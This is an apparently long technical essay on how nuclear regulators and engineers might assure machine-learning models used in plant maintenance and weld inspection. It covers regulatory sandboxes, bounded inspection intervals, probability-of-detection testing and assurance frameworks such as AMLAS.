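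The rules are flexible largely because most requirements don't specify that a human must carry out an action, and most don't prescribe a calculation method. Nuclear Engineering International reports two exceptions. The regulations require physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness, which is a material's resistance to crack growth. An owner therefore couldn't simply replace the required fracture-toughness model with a neural network trained on past results.

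SwRI found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category, and the closest to maintenance, covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. Guides in this category often assume that a technician carries out the test. SwRI also judged that the guidance on specialised calculations is generally insufficient for evaluating AI.

"Generally sufficient" therefore means that the rules seldom stand in the way of AI, but an inspector may still not know how to judge a particular model. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that without guidance, applicants and evaluators both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. SwRI had recommended new guidance on data quality, fail-safe design and systematic testing for rare events. The NRC working group that considered the recommendations preferred various kinds of guidance, matched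 to each use, and counted both writing new regulations and changing nothing among its less desirable options.

### The British sandbox of 2023

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a realistic but hypothetical proposal, with no approval at stake. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the world's first in the nuclear industry. Their *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* gives the results, which they describe as findings rather than formal positions.

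One of its two cases concerned structural integrity, meaning whether vessels, pipes and other structures will hold. The original proposal was that AI would use plant data to help demonstrate that components were reliable, and possibly support probabilistic estimates of their remaining life. The participants found that too challenging, so they moved the probabilistic part to a separate workshop and kept a narrower claim, that inspection would find defects before the component failed.

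In the hypothetical plant, human inspectors supported by modelling had about a 90 percent probability of detection. The AI system could work as an adviser that recommends items for inspection, or as a supervisor, in which case nobody would inspect an item it marked as unnecessary.

The consultancy Adelard drafted a mock safety, security and environment case with the same three claims about requirements as the mock cases ONR reported in 2026. Adelard also claimed that a system meeting those requirements would be acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. This last claim is easy to overlook, but it matters because a model could meet a requirement to find 90 percent of defects and still miss every defect of the most dangerous type. Adelard then asked which properties of the AI component could affect the whole system, including its operators, and argued that other measures kept those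 effects under control.

The participants described three ways a model could contribute to inspection decisions. At present, a panel of experts decides, using the results of manual and automatic inspections. A model could analyse the inspection report and give the panel another opinion, and the participants suggested that one panel member might represent it. In a more autonomous arrangement, the model would make the decisions instead of the panel, and people could review them. In the most autonomous one, it would act on continuous monitoring data without review.

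They recommended introducing AI in phases, first as an adviser and later as a supervisor, starting with equipment that has no safety significance. In its 2026 sandbox, ONR similarly suggested extra protective measures during early operation. Running the model in parallel with a fixed or differently built model might help reveal errors, but the 2023 participants doubted that users would always recognise a failure. They also thought it would be difficult to train a model to detect a broken camera or bad lighting, and wanted non-AI protection against those faults.

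Another group in the sandbox, working on a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glovebox, concluded that nobody could currently give a reliability figure for the AI component, and that such a figure might encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had also failed. ONR and the Environment Agency then extended the group's conclusion to AI components in general.

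Where an AI failure could have significant consequences, their alternative is for the user to assume that the component has failed, setting its probability of failure to 1. The rest of the system must then be safe despite that failure. The regulators intend this to apply until someone develops adequate ways to assess the uncertainty in AI.

Assuming that the model has failed matters more when it acts as a supervisor than when it acts as an adviser. If one of 100 welds is cracked, inspectors who examine every weld find the crack with probability 0.9. An adviser that only suggests extra checks can fail completely without lowering that probability. A supervisor might remove 60 welds from the list. If it keeps a cracked weld on the list 95 percent of the time, the chance of finding the crack is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. But if we assume that the model has failed, the cracked weld is among the 60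 and the chance is zero. Under this assumption, an owner could not justify supervisory use for important welds unless something else guaranteed that somebody would examine each weld in time.

The separate workshop on plant data produced a more graduated approach, by safety significance. For components of low significance, machine learning could feed automated processes and let companies try out ideas safely. For components of higher significance, it could help to optimise safety margins if engineers treated its uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant components, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case, though the technique might show how conservative the existing margins are.

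The grading is not fully consistent with the assumption that the model is certain to fail, because an engineer who uses a model to reduce a margin relies on it to some extent, even after adding a generous allowance for error. The sandbox did not settle how large that allowance should be, and the participants thought it would be difficult even to define how conservative an AI output is.

### Anomaly detection in RegLab #1

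The British exercise led to an international pilot in November 2024. The pilot covered governance and human involvement in two applications, one of which was "defining plant maintenance autonomously" (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then set up a larger project called RegLab, which runs until September 2027.

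The first cycle, RegLab #1, examined a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in real-time plant data. Regulators, operators and technology developers built a mock case and discussed it over two workshops. They saw earlier detection, better safety margins and lower costs as possible benefits. But they concluded that explainable AI was not enough on its own where a failure could seriously affect safety, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They wanted defence in depth to remain the foundation.

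An explanation of a model's output gives limited protection. If a model monitoring the cooling-water pump raises an alarm and shows that bearing temperature caused it, an analyst can check the temperature. But if the model misses a worn bearing, there is no alarm, so nobody has a reason to ask for an explanation.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the protections that participants discussed. Tight boundaries would stop the model from operating outside the conditions in its training data. Fixed rules or physics models could check its output, or the model could serve as a second analysis alongside a conventional one. The participants particularly emphasized diverse and redundant barriers for using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Doing so reduces the existing margin, so a wrong output does more harm. They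 also found that technical justification remained a challenge, and recommended working groups to write guidance on verification, practical boundaries and residual risk.

### A limit on the model's advice

Inspection dates give a simple example of bounding. Suppose a known type of crack takes at least nine years to grow from a size inspectors can find to one that threatens a pipe. If the owner inspects each weld every four years, at least two inspections fall within that time. If each has a 0.9 chance of finding the crack, and the two are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

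The owner now adds a model that can bring an inspection forward as far as it likes but can never delay one past four years:

next inspection = the earlier of the model's date and the last inspection plus four years

Suppose a weld was last inspected in 2026. If the model gave 2028 for the next inspection, the inspection would take place that year. If the model gave 2033, the inspection would take place in 2030. A few lines of conventional software, or a planner checking a calendar, can enforce this rule.

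The limit caps the delay caused by any error that makes the model too optimistic about timing. The model may miss the crack, underestimate its growth, receive data from a dead sensor or lose accuracy as the plant ages, and the crew will still arrive within four years. The owner doesn't need to know why or how often the model is wrong. The limit also works if the model makes the same mistake at twenty plants.

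This protection depends on how short the maximum interval between inspections is. If the owner is impressed by the model and raises the maximum to six years, only one inspection is certain to fall within the nine years, and the chance of missing the crack rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. The model may well catch many of those cracks, but the owner can no longer ignore how reliable it is.

The limit doesn't protect against damage that grows faster than the engineers expected. A new kind of crack that takes three years to become dangerous could form and reach that point between two inspections. The model hasn't made this worse, since the old schedule had the same gap, but the safety claim is no more reliable than the engineers' estimate of crack growth.

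Needless early inspections also get past the other protections, and they can introduce faults. If a model raises false alarms on 5 percent of 200 pumps each year, crews would open ten pumps unnecessarily. If one opening in 100 introduces a fault, those openings would cause about one extra fault every ten years. An owner might therefore also limit how many early inspections a model can trigger, or require a second sign of trouble before a crew opens a pump.

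If the owner words the limit carelessly, it may not protect against some errors. Suppose the model recommends inspecting one weld early, in year two, and the planning software records the whole pipe as inspected. The other welds then wait until year six. The four-year clock has to run separately for each weld and restart only after an inspection that would have found the crack.

A limit on dates also doesn't help if the model recommends the wrong repair or if its opinion affects the inspector. An inspector who knows that the model rates a weld as healthy may look less carefully. If that reduced the probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of missing the crack twice would rise from 1 percent to 4 percent. Experiments on human checking provide evidence about how likely such an effect is. An owner can reduce the risk by withholding the model's opinion until the inspector has recorded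 a result.

### A limit that the NRC has accepted

US nuclear plants already have a limit of this kind for calibrating pressure transmitters, which turn pressure into an electrical signal. Plants use several transmitters to measure the same pressure, and technicians traditionally calibrate them during refuelling outages. AMS proposed comparing the transmitters with one another while the plant runs and calibrating those that drift from the group. The method uses statistical averaging, not machine learning, but it changes maintenance in the way owners hope recommendation models will.

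Comparing each transmitter with the average of the group misses a drift that all of them share. If four transmitters all read 100 and one drifts up by 4, the average rises to 101 and the faulty transmitter reads 3 above it. If all four drift up by 4, the average rises to 104 and none of them differs from it.

AMS told the NRC that this was not a problem, because nuclear-grade transmitters drift at random rather than together in the same direction. According to the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, many fuel cycles of monitoring at Britain's Sizewell B plant had produced no evidence of common drift. The NRC's staff still wanted protection against it. Under the method they reviewed, technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group within a maximum interval, called a backstop, however well the group appears to agree. The NRC accepted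 AMS's report based on a final evaluation dated August 2021.

Sizewell B also allows a rare direct comparison, because the plant ran monitoring and manual calibration at the same time. Their results agreed in 81.8 percent of cases. In 17.7 percent, monitoring flagged a transmitter that manual calibration showed to be acceptable, which wastes work but is safe. In about 0.5 percent, manual calibration revealed a problem that monitoring had missed. AMS considered these misses acceptable because conventional practice would typically have produced more human errors over the same period.

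The 0.5 percent is a share of all calibrations, most of which probably involved healthy transmitters. AMS also reports in its submission that about 10 percent of transmitters typically need adjusting. If Sizewell was similar, monitoring missed roughly one in twenty of the transmitters that needed adjusting. That is still a good result, though worse than one in 200. The same arithmetic applies to any model that screens mostly healthy equipment.

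Plants can adjust the backstop later if the monitoring data support the change, which is reasonable where the data include new manual calibrations. But transmitters that drift together can still agree with each other, so an owner who lengthened the backstop because they agreed would weaken the protection against common drift, which the monitoring cannot detect.

### If the model gets no credit, why use it?

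One objection to this position is that if the safety case assumes the model always fails, the owner gets no credit for anything the model does well and may see little reason to pay for it.

A model can improve safety without being counted in the safety claim. In the weld example, two fixed inspections miss 1 percent of cracks. If the model independently catches 60 percent of the cracks that they would miss, the actual figure falls to 0.4 percent. The figure in the safety case stays at 1 percent, so the public is safer than claimed. The owner can use a best estimate of the model's performance to decide whether to buy it, and a pessimistic assumption to decide whether the plant is safe without it. Participants in the 2023 sandbox thought that best-estimate output from AI might not help a safety case but could help operations.

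Using models as advisers works well for detecting problems earlier but much less well for reducing inspectors' radiation dose. A model that can only add inspections will, if anything, increase that dose. Reducing it means skipping some inspections, and the owner then has to explain why that is safe.

Owners have some room to do this without relying on the model. If an owner inspects every two years but the safety case requires inspection only every four, the model could help decide which welds can wait the full four years, and the claimed 1 percent would still hold. But the owner would give up real protection, because four inspections in nine years miss far fewer cracks than two. In Britain the owner would have to show that the risk was still as low as reasonably practicable. The sandbox suggested that this might be possible if the inspectors did more useful work elsewhere or avoided unnecessary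 radiation dose.

Protective conditions can also cost too much, as the history of calibration monitoring shows. The NRC first approved the general approach in 2000, with fourteen conditions. Shumaker, in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, reports that the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the approval. AMS says the NRC has approved licence amendments for six reactor units since the 2021 approval. The owners of those units do get credit for monitoring, because they can skip calibrations, but the method is a simple statistical one with decades of plant data behind it, and the backstop is still in place.

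Many companies want more from machine learning than advice. CNSC's *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes an industry that hopes to replace parts only when an AI system indicates that they need it, which promises very large savings. Under a fixed maximum interval, the crew would still replace or inspect the part on time, and most of those savings would disappear. To get them, an owner must remove or lengthen that interval, and then needs evidence of how often the model is wrong.

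## The second position: assure the model itself with evidence specific to machine learning

People who hold the second position think that if a model does one task and doesn't change after training, owners can find out how often it is wrong and then make a limited safety claim for it. For a neural network that marks cracks in X-ray images of welds, the claim might be that it finds at least 90 percent of cracks above a stated size, in one type of weld, on images from one type of equipment.

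A general-purpose language model is a much worse candidate for this kind of assurance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what such a system can do only after training it, and that the supplier may update it outside the owner's control. The owner may then be using a different version from the one it tested. An owner that runs a frozen weld model on its own computers avoids this problem.

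### A safety case for a crack-finding model

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a method for building a model and its safety case together. The method is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use. It has six stages, and developers may repeat earlier ones when a later one exposes a problem. An imaginary model that reads X-ray images of pipe welds at a nuclear plant can illustrate each stage.

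In the first stage, engineers set the scope by working out how the model's errors could contribute to an accident. Here, the model could pass a cracked weld that nobody looks at again, and the pipe would eventually leak. The engineers then write a safety requirement that doesn't mention machine learning. For example, the inspection must identify any crack that could grow through the pipe wall before the next inspection. The evidence is the plant's hazard analysis, a description of the welds and the X-ray equipment, and an account of who checks the model's output. If an ultrasonic inspection follows, the engineers can require less of the model. If they count on a radiographer to catch its errors, they have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

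In the second stage, the engineers turn this into measurable requirements. A performance requirement might be that the model finds 90 percent of cracks longer than 5 millimetres and flags no more than 5 percent of sound welds. A robustness requirement might be that it does so at every pipe thickness and X-ray exposure the plant uses. Specialists then review the numbers, or simulate an inspection that just meets them, to check that the plant would be safe. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers often leave requirements implicit in the training data. This works badly for rare dangerous events, because the data contain few of them.

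The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from a different X-ray machine may not be relevant. Completeness is difficult because the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road-sign model with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that developers can rarely cover every combination, but expect them to identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. For the weld model, the data might lack examples of cracks in the thickest pipes.

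Accuracy depends largely on the labels. In one study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30 percent when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote. A weld inspector can sometimes get a more reliable label by cutting the weld open. Balance also matters. A set of 10,000 defect images is less useful than its size suggests if 9,900 of them show pores, which are small gas bubbles, and only 100 show cracks.

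The developers train the model on one set of images and test it on a second. A separate team collects a third set for verification, looking for realistic images on which the model might fail, and keeps this set from the developers. Otherwise the developers could train a model that gets those images right but still fails on similar ones.

The fourth stage is training, and its evidence is a log of the developers' decisions and the results of their own tests. One important decision is the threshold at which the model flags an image. Lowering it will make the model find more cracks but also flag more sound welds, so the log should explain why the developers chose the threshold they did.

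In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers run the hidden images through the model. They should report results for each kind of defect and each condition, since a good average can conceal a bad result for cracks in thick pipes. They can also use mathematical proof, for instance to show that the model's answer for a certain image will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that this is much use by itself. A proof about one image doesn't show how a model will perform on road images taken in the rain, or on weld images taken with the X-ray source in the wrong place.

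In the last stage, deployment, engineers test the model within the inspection process, perhaps by running it alongside the inspectors for a while without acting on its output. They list the errors they expect and how the system will respond to each, and they monitor whether the plant still matches the assumptions behind the tests. In the weld example, software could reject an image that is too dark and send it to a radiographer.

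AMLAS makes it hard to overlook a missing piece of evidence, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A developer could complete all six stages with images of only a dozen cracks. AMLAS also has little track record in this field. The case studies in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* cover wildfire detection from satellites, emergency braking for pedestrians and the treatment of sepsis.

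### The international standards are still in draft

The current edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). International committees have since tried to say more precisely which uses are acceptable. In January 2024 they published ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements.

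TR 5469 sorts AI by where it sits in relation to a safety function. Applied to the pumped-storage station, whose safety function stops the pumps when the reservoir is full, its usage levels look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A model decides when to stop the pumps |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model diagnoses a faulty level sensor |
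| B1 | Used only in development, and can determine how the finished function decides | A model generates the logic that stops the pumps |
| B2 | Used only in development, without that power | A model sorts test results for the designers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model advises when to test the level sensor |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer forecasts electricity demand |

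It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough on their own for class II, and existing techniques don't work for class III. A dam behaviour formula with five coefficients could be class I. A crack-finding neural network fits better in class II, if its developers can fill the gaps with the kind of evidence AMLAS calls for.

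In its 2023 draft of the report, ISO/IEC linked these difficulties to how well people understand the process being modelled. Engineers can show that a model is compatible with safety requirements where science already explains how the inputs determine the output, but this is hard where it doesn't. ISO/IEC also warned that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, and that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that people tested.

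Developers have an incentive to aim for level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system aimed at that level, which forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators can use the forecast to act early, but a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it and still closes the shutdown valve if the forecast is wrong.

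Maintenance advice is harder to separate in this way. If a model wrongly advises an owner to put off testing that valve, the valve may not close when the crew needs it. Most recommendation models for safety equipment therefore seem to belong at level C, even when they run on a computer not connected to the plant.

The successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 sets them out for use with existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October. The text may therefore change after a supplier claims to follow it.

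The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, has guidance that companies can use now, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*. According to ONR, it covers ten "pillars" of risk and draws heavily on IEC 61508. It deals with hazard analysis, specification, verification and the choice of data, and explains how to build an assurance case. It lacks the authority of an international standard, but ONR lists it among the documents shaping good practice.

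### How the nuclear industry tests inspectors

The nuclear industry already relies on the judgement of human inspectors, whose inner workings nobody can trace. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) explains that inspectors find flaws in noisy materials, such as austenitic stainless-steel welds, by recognising patterns, and that no simple signal threshold is enough. The industry tests inspectors on specimens with known flaws rather than asking them to write down their rules in full. It can give a model the same test, which is probably the best argument for the second position.

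In Europe, the process is called qualification, and the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes the methodology. The latest issue, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), combines a technical justification with practical trials. The justification is a written case, based on physics, calculation and past experience, that the method should work. In the trials, inspectors look for flaws in test pieces. Assessors can vary the effort to suit the situation. ENIQ (2025) notes that the US rules for performance demonstration, in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, also vary between components.

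ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) is a recommended practice for models, and the 2026 methodology adds it to the list of supporting documents. Qualification bodies interviewed for *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* thought the existing framework was flexible enough to cover an inspection system with a machine-learning component.

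European qualification generally ends in a statement about whether there is high confidence that the inspection will perform as required (Gandossi and Simola, 2007, *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*). An owner who wants to calculate how often the inspection will miss a cracked weld also needs a number.

The usual way to get one is to count detections. Suppose a system finds exactly 90 percent of cracks of a certain size. Its chance of finding 29 out of 29, if the trials are independent, is

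0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A worse system would have an even smaller chance. So if a system finds all 29, engineers can claim 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. This means that a system below 90 percent would pass the test less than one time in 20. Finding 28 out of 28 isn't enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052, which is above 0.05. A system that misses one crack must find 45 out of 46 to support the same claim.

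The result holds only for cracks of that size, so engineers usually test a range of sizes and fit a curve of the probability of detection against crack size. They then report the smallest crack that the system finds 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence.

Good systems often fail the 29-crack test. One that finds 95 percent of cracks will pass only about 23 percent of the time, and one that finds 99 percent will pass about 75 percent of the time. A supplier that fails will want to try again, but a system that finds exactly 90 percent has about a 21 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even with fresh specimens each time. Assessors therefore have to count the failures as well as the pass. This is a bigger problem with models than with people, since a developer can produce a hundred versions of a model in a week and submit the one that happens to score best.

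A model could pass by flagging every image, so the trial also needs sound specimens. By the same calculation, 29 sound specimens without a false call support the claim that the false-call rate is below 10 percent. At a plant with 1,000 sound welds, that rate could still lead to nearly 100 unnecessary reviews.

In the earlier example, lengthening the inspection interval from four years to six raised the chance of missing a crack from 1 percent to 10 percent, because only one inspection was then certain to come in time. To keep the chance at 1 percent, that inspection would have to find 99 percent of cracks. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 299 detections in 299 specimens, about ten times as many specimens as before. Such a test would be expensive but possible, and passing it would justify the longer interval, which the first position rules out.

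### What plant trials can measure

EPRI's trials with reactor lids show that false alarms are much easier to measure than misses. If a lid has no cracks, everything the model flags is a false alarm, and one lid provides miles of data. But that lid can't be used to measure how many cracks the model would miss. Because plants have few cracks, the detection rate has to come mainly from specimens, though plant data can supply the false-alarm rate.

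Tests on specimens have given encouraging results. The Finnish work reports that models have recently outperformed human inspectors at flaw-detection tasks once considered impossible to automate. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (2021) applies deep learning to ultrasonic scans of the fuel channels in some reactors. But an owner comparing such results needs the detection rate and the false-call rate at the same threshold, because a developer can improve either rate by worsening the other.

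In its guide to software that helps people find defects in digital X-ray images, the American standards body ASTM (2021) treats a false call as less serious than a missed defect, as EPRI does. The guide covers only software that does not change after qualification.

### Weld images in the 2026 sandbox

ONR's 2026 sandbox tried this position on real industrial proposals. It ran for seven months, up to March 2026, and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, proposed a system that reads X-ray images of welds, which was the closest of the proposals to maintenance.

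A human radiographer now looks for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and places where the metal has failed to fuse. Under the proposal, one model would separate images with defects from those without, and a second would sort the defects into those that are acceptable and those that need action. ONR estimates the possible benefit at about £20 million for a typical new power station.

The target is the industry's usual 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. If one model finds defects and a second classifies them, both must do better than 90 percent. For example, if the first finds 95 percent of serious defects and the second correctly classifies 95 percent of those, the pair identifies 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. An assessor should test the two together, since a faint crack that is hard to detect may also be hard to classify.

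People would look at only a sample of the cleared images. Suppose the models detect 90 percent of defects, and a radiographer samples 10 percent of the cleared images and finds 90 percent of the defects in that sample. The radiographer would then catch only 9 percent of the defects that the models missed, raising overall detection to just under 91 percent. Sampling is still worth doing because over time it could show that the models were getting worse, but the safety of any particular weld would depend largely on the models or on some later protection, such as a pressure test.

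ONR found this kind of model easier to validate than most AI. It has one task, its developers train it on labelled images, and it doesn't learn in service. A person can check a radiograph to see whether the defect the model marked is there. No such simple check exists for a general-purpose generative model.

Nuclear manufacturers make good welds, however, so they have few flawed ones to train a model on. ONR wants developers to consider at the start whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be appropriate.

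The developers trained and tested their models on images of each type of defect, with no normal images in either set. Such a test can show whether a model distinguishes a pore from a lack of fusion. However, the first model is meant to separate defective welds from sound ones, and an assessor can't judge how often it would flag a sound weld until the developers add normal images.

The sandbox also covered nuclear waste. In one proposal, a model visually identifies certain items and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. The model currently finds about 80 percent of the items. The existing manual process combines human inspection with gamma checks and has sent nothing to the wrong place. The operator wants to work faster without losing that record. Whether a model performs well enough depends on the role it is given.

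ONR identified "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it had limited information and this isn't a formal regulatory position. Whether a system meets the safety requirements will depend on its detailed design and use. So a British operator can take a weld model to the regulator without waiting for new rules, but it still has to produce the evidence. Contracts could make that evidence harder to get, since ONR expects that suppliers may cite intellectual property when operators ask for details of a model or its training data.

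ONR also sees signs that suitable system designs may make it possible to show that AI is adequately safe in some applications. This partly supports the first position, because the design around the model would provide some of the safety. An operator might combine the two positions by testing the model's detection rate and keeping a fixed interval that limits the harm if the test was misleading.

### Are the specimens like real cracks?

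The 29-crack calculation depends on the specimens. If a workshop cuts 29 neat slots with the same tool, a model may find all of them and still miss a real stress-corrosion crack, which can be tight, branched and a poor reflector of ultrasound. The trials also aren't independent, because a model that can find one of the slots can probably find the others. The 29 detections may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

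Real cracks of the same size also differ. Suppose half of them are open and the model finds 98 percent of those, while the other half are tight and it finds 82 percent. The average is 90 percent, so the model meets the target. But at a plant where nearly all the cracks are tight, it would miss about 18 percent, almost twice as many as the owner expects. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) discusses a remedy that Li and colleagues proposed in 2014. Where safety is involved, engineers would report a low point in the range of detection probabilities instead of the average. In this example, the owner would claim something close to 82 percent.

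Human inspectors face the same problem, and the industry accepts their qualification. But a trained person who has seen only open cracks knows in general what a crack is and may recognise a tight one. It isn't safe to assume the same of a network trained on a few hundred images, so a model probably needs a wider variety of specimens than a person does.

Flawed specimens are costly to make, so developers use synthetic flaws. They can record the signal from a real crack, change its size or position, and insert it into a recording of unflawed metal, so a few cracks can yield thousands of training examples. According to the Finnish work, this kind of data augmentation made the recent results possible.

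I see little objection to training on synthetic flaws. If they are poor, the model will do badly on real ones, and a good test will show it. Testing on synthetic flaws is more doubtful. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 variants of five real cracks and the model finds every one. The developer has good evidence that changes in size and position don't confuse the model, but has sampled the variety of real cracks only five times. The model could even learn to recognise traces of the editing, and would then do very well on the test but fail at the plant.

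Synthetic flaws can provide some evidence if the developer validates them. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers who use simulation to identify how it differs from the real world and show that the differences don't matter. For the weld model, the developer could make synthetic copies of real cracks left out of the training data, and check that the model finds and misses the same cracks in both the real and synthetic versions. If it does, the synthetic flaws can fill in the sizes and positions between the real specimens. They can't represent a type of crack that nobody has recorded. Dam owners are in a worse position because they have no test pieces and would have to rely on simulated damage.

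### From finding flaws to forecasting failures

Success in finding cracks doesn't carry over directly to predicting failures. An engineer can cut a specimen open to see whether it is cracked, but has to wait to check a forecast that a pump will last eight more years. To repeat the 29-crack test for pumps, an owner would need to run 29 comparable pumps until they failed. The pumps' duties, lubricants and repairs would change in the meantime, so the last few results might reflect different operating conditions from the first.

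The forecast also depends on more than the part's current condition. Two identical cracks can grow at different rates if one pipe heats and cools every week and the other runs steadily. Even perfect measurements of both cracks contain no information about next year's operating schedule. ONR expects a fresh assessment of the safety case even when an operator transfers a model to a similar function in a different setting. Going from detection to forecasting is a bigger change because the function itself is different.

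Engineers can get part of the way by using the model only for detection and conventional methods for the rest. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces how engineers working on aircraft, reactors and civil structures came to use detection probabilities in calculations of reliability and in inspection planning. Suppose a weld has a 1 percent chance of containing a crack, and a model with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-call rate finds nothing. The chance that there is a crack after all is

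(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. An engineer can combine this figure with a physical model of crack growth to decide when to inspect the weld again. The machine-learning part of the argument is then a detection rate that someone has measured, and the forecast comes from a growth calculation that other engineers can check.

The second position therefore helps an owner most with inspection models, and much less with models that rank pumps for replacement or predict when a turbine will fail. For models of the latter kind, an owner can follow all six stages of AMLAS and still lack the test results that the fifth stage requires.

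## The third position: do not rely on a model whose failures cannot be bounded

People who hold the third position would not let a safety claim depend on a model unless its failures can be bounded, meaning there is evidence that it fails less often than some stated rate. If an owner can't test a pump forecast, these people would not rely on it for safety just because it has been right so far, even though the model may be very reliable.

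### The argument, and who accepts it

The argument has four premises:

1. Protection against a serious accident may fail only very rarely.
2. Tests can't show that a model's failure rate is low enough.
3. Engineers can't fill the gap by analysing how the model works inside.
4. A safety claim may depend on a component only if tests or analysis bound its failures.

If all four are true, no claim about protection against a serious accident may depend on a model.

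| Premise | People who would use models only as advisers | People who would assure the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low failure rate | Accept | Accept for the plant as a whole, but not for every inspection within it |
| 2. Tests can't show it | Accept | Accept for one failure in 10,000, but not for 90 percent detection |
| 3. Analysis can't fill the gap | Accept | Mostly accept for neural networks |
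| 4. A claim needs a bound | Accept | Accept, and try to supply the bound |

Supporters of the second position therefore mainly dispute how reliable the model has to be. The industry requires weld inspections to find 90 percent of cracks, and gets the rest of its safety from repeated inspections, design margins and shutdown systems.

Supporters of the first position accept the whole argument, so they base the safety claim on other protections. A strict sceptic also objects to a model that only gives advice. This objection needs a fifth premise, that people will come to depend on the advice whatever the safety case says. The Ringhals trial gives this premise some support, since analysts who checked everything at first were confident in the model within several days.

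### The research behind the second and third premises

In April 2026, ONR published two research reports by Adelard under the number ONR-RRR-133. The longer one, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), explains why the usual ways of gaining confidence in software don't work well for trained models.

Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values. If a pump trip behaves correctly just above and just below the water level at which it should act, they can infer that it works at other levels too. The inference is sound only if testers can find the boundaries and the program behaves predictably between them. A trained model may meet neither condition, and researchers have found errors far from any expected boundary. For example, a model that finds 5-millimetre and 7-millimetre cracks might miss a 6-millimetre one.

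Correcting an error is also harder. A programmer can usually repair one fault and test the parts of the program it affects. Retraining a model to correct one mistake changes how it responds to every input, and Adelard expects this to introduce new errors. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a noticeably different model. The developer therefore has to repeat all the tests after each correction.

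There is little evidence that a model's confidence score matches its chance of being right, and Adelard advises operators not to rely on such scores in service. Sending only the low-confidence cases to a person could therefore miss some of the model's mistakes, such as a defective weld that it passes with 99 percent confidence.

Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software. ONR therefore finds that there is no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. It also finds that many other uses are possible.

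These two findings are compatible because British law doesn't require every component to be highly reliable. If a model removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is tolerable, using it may be part of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard would look for that justification in the whole system, including how it detects the model's errors and recovers from them.

The shorter report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), proposes starting with the least risky uses. It rates risk by how much a failure would affect safety and whether people could detect it. A failure with a minor effect is low risk if people can detect it and medium risk if they can't. A significant effect raises those ratings to medium and high. The scheme leaves out how often the model fails, because that may be too hard to determine.

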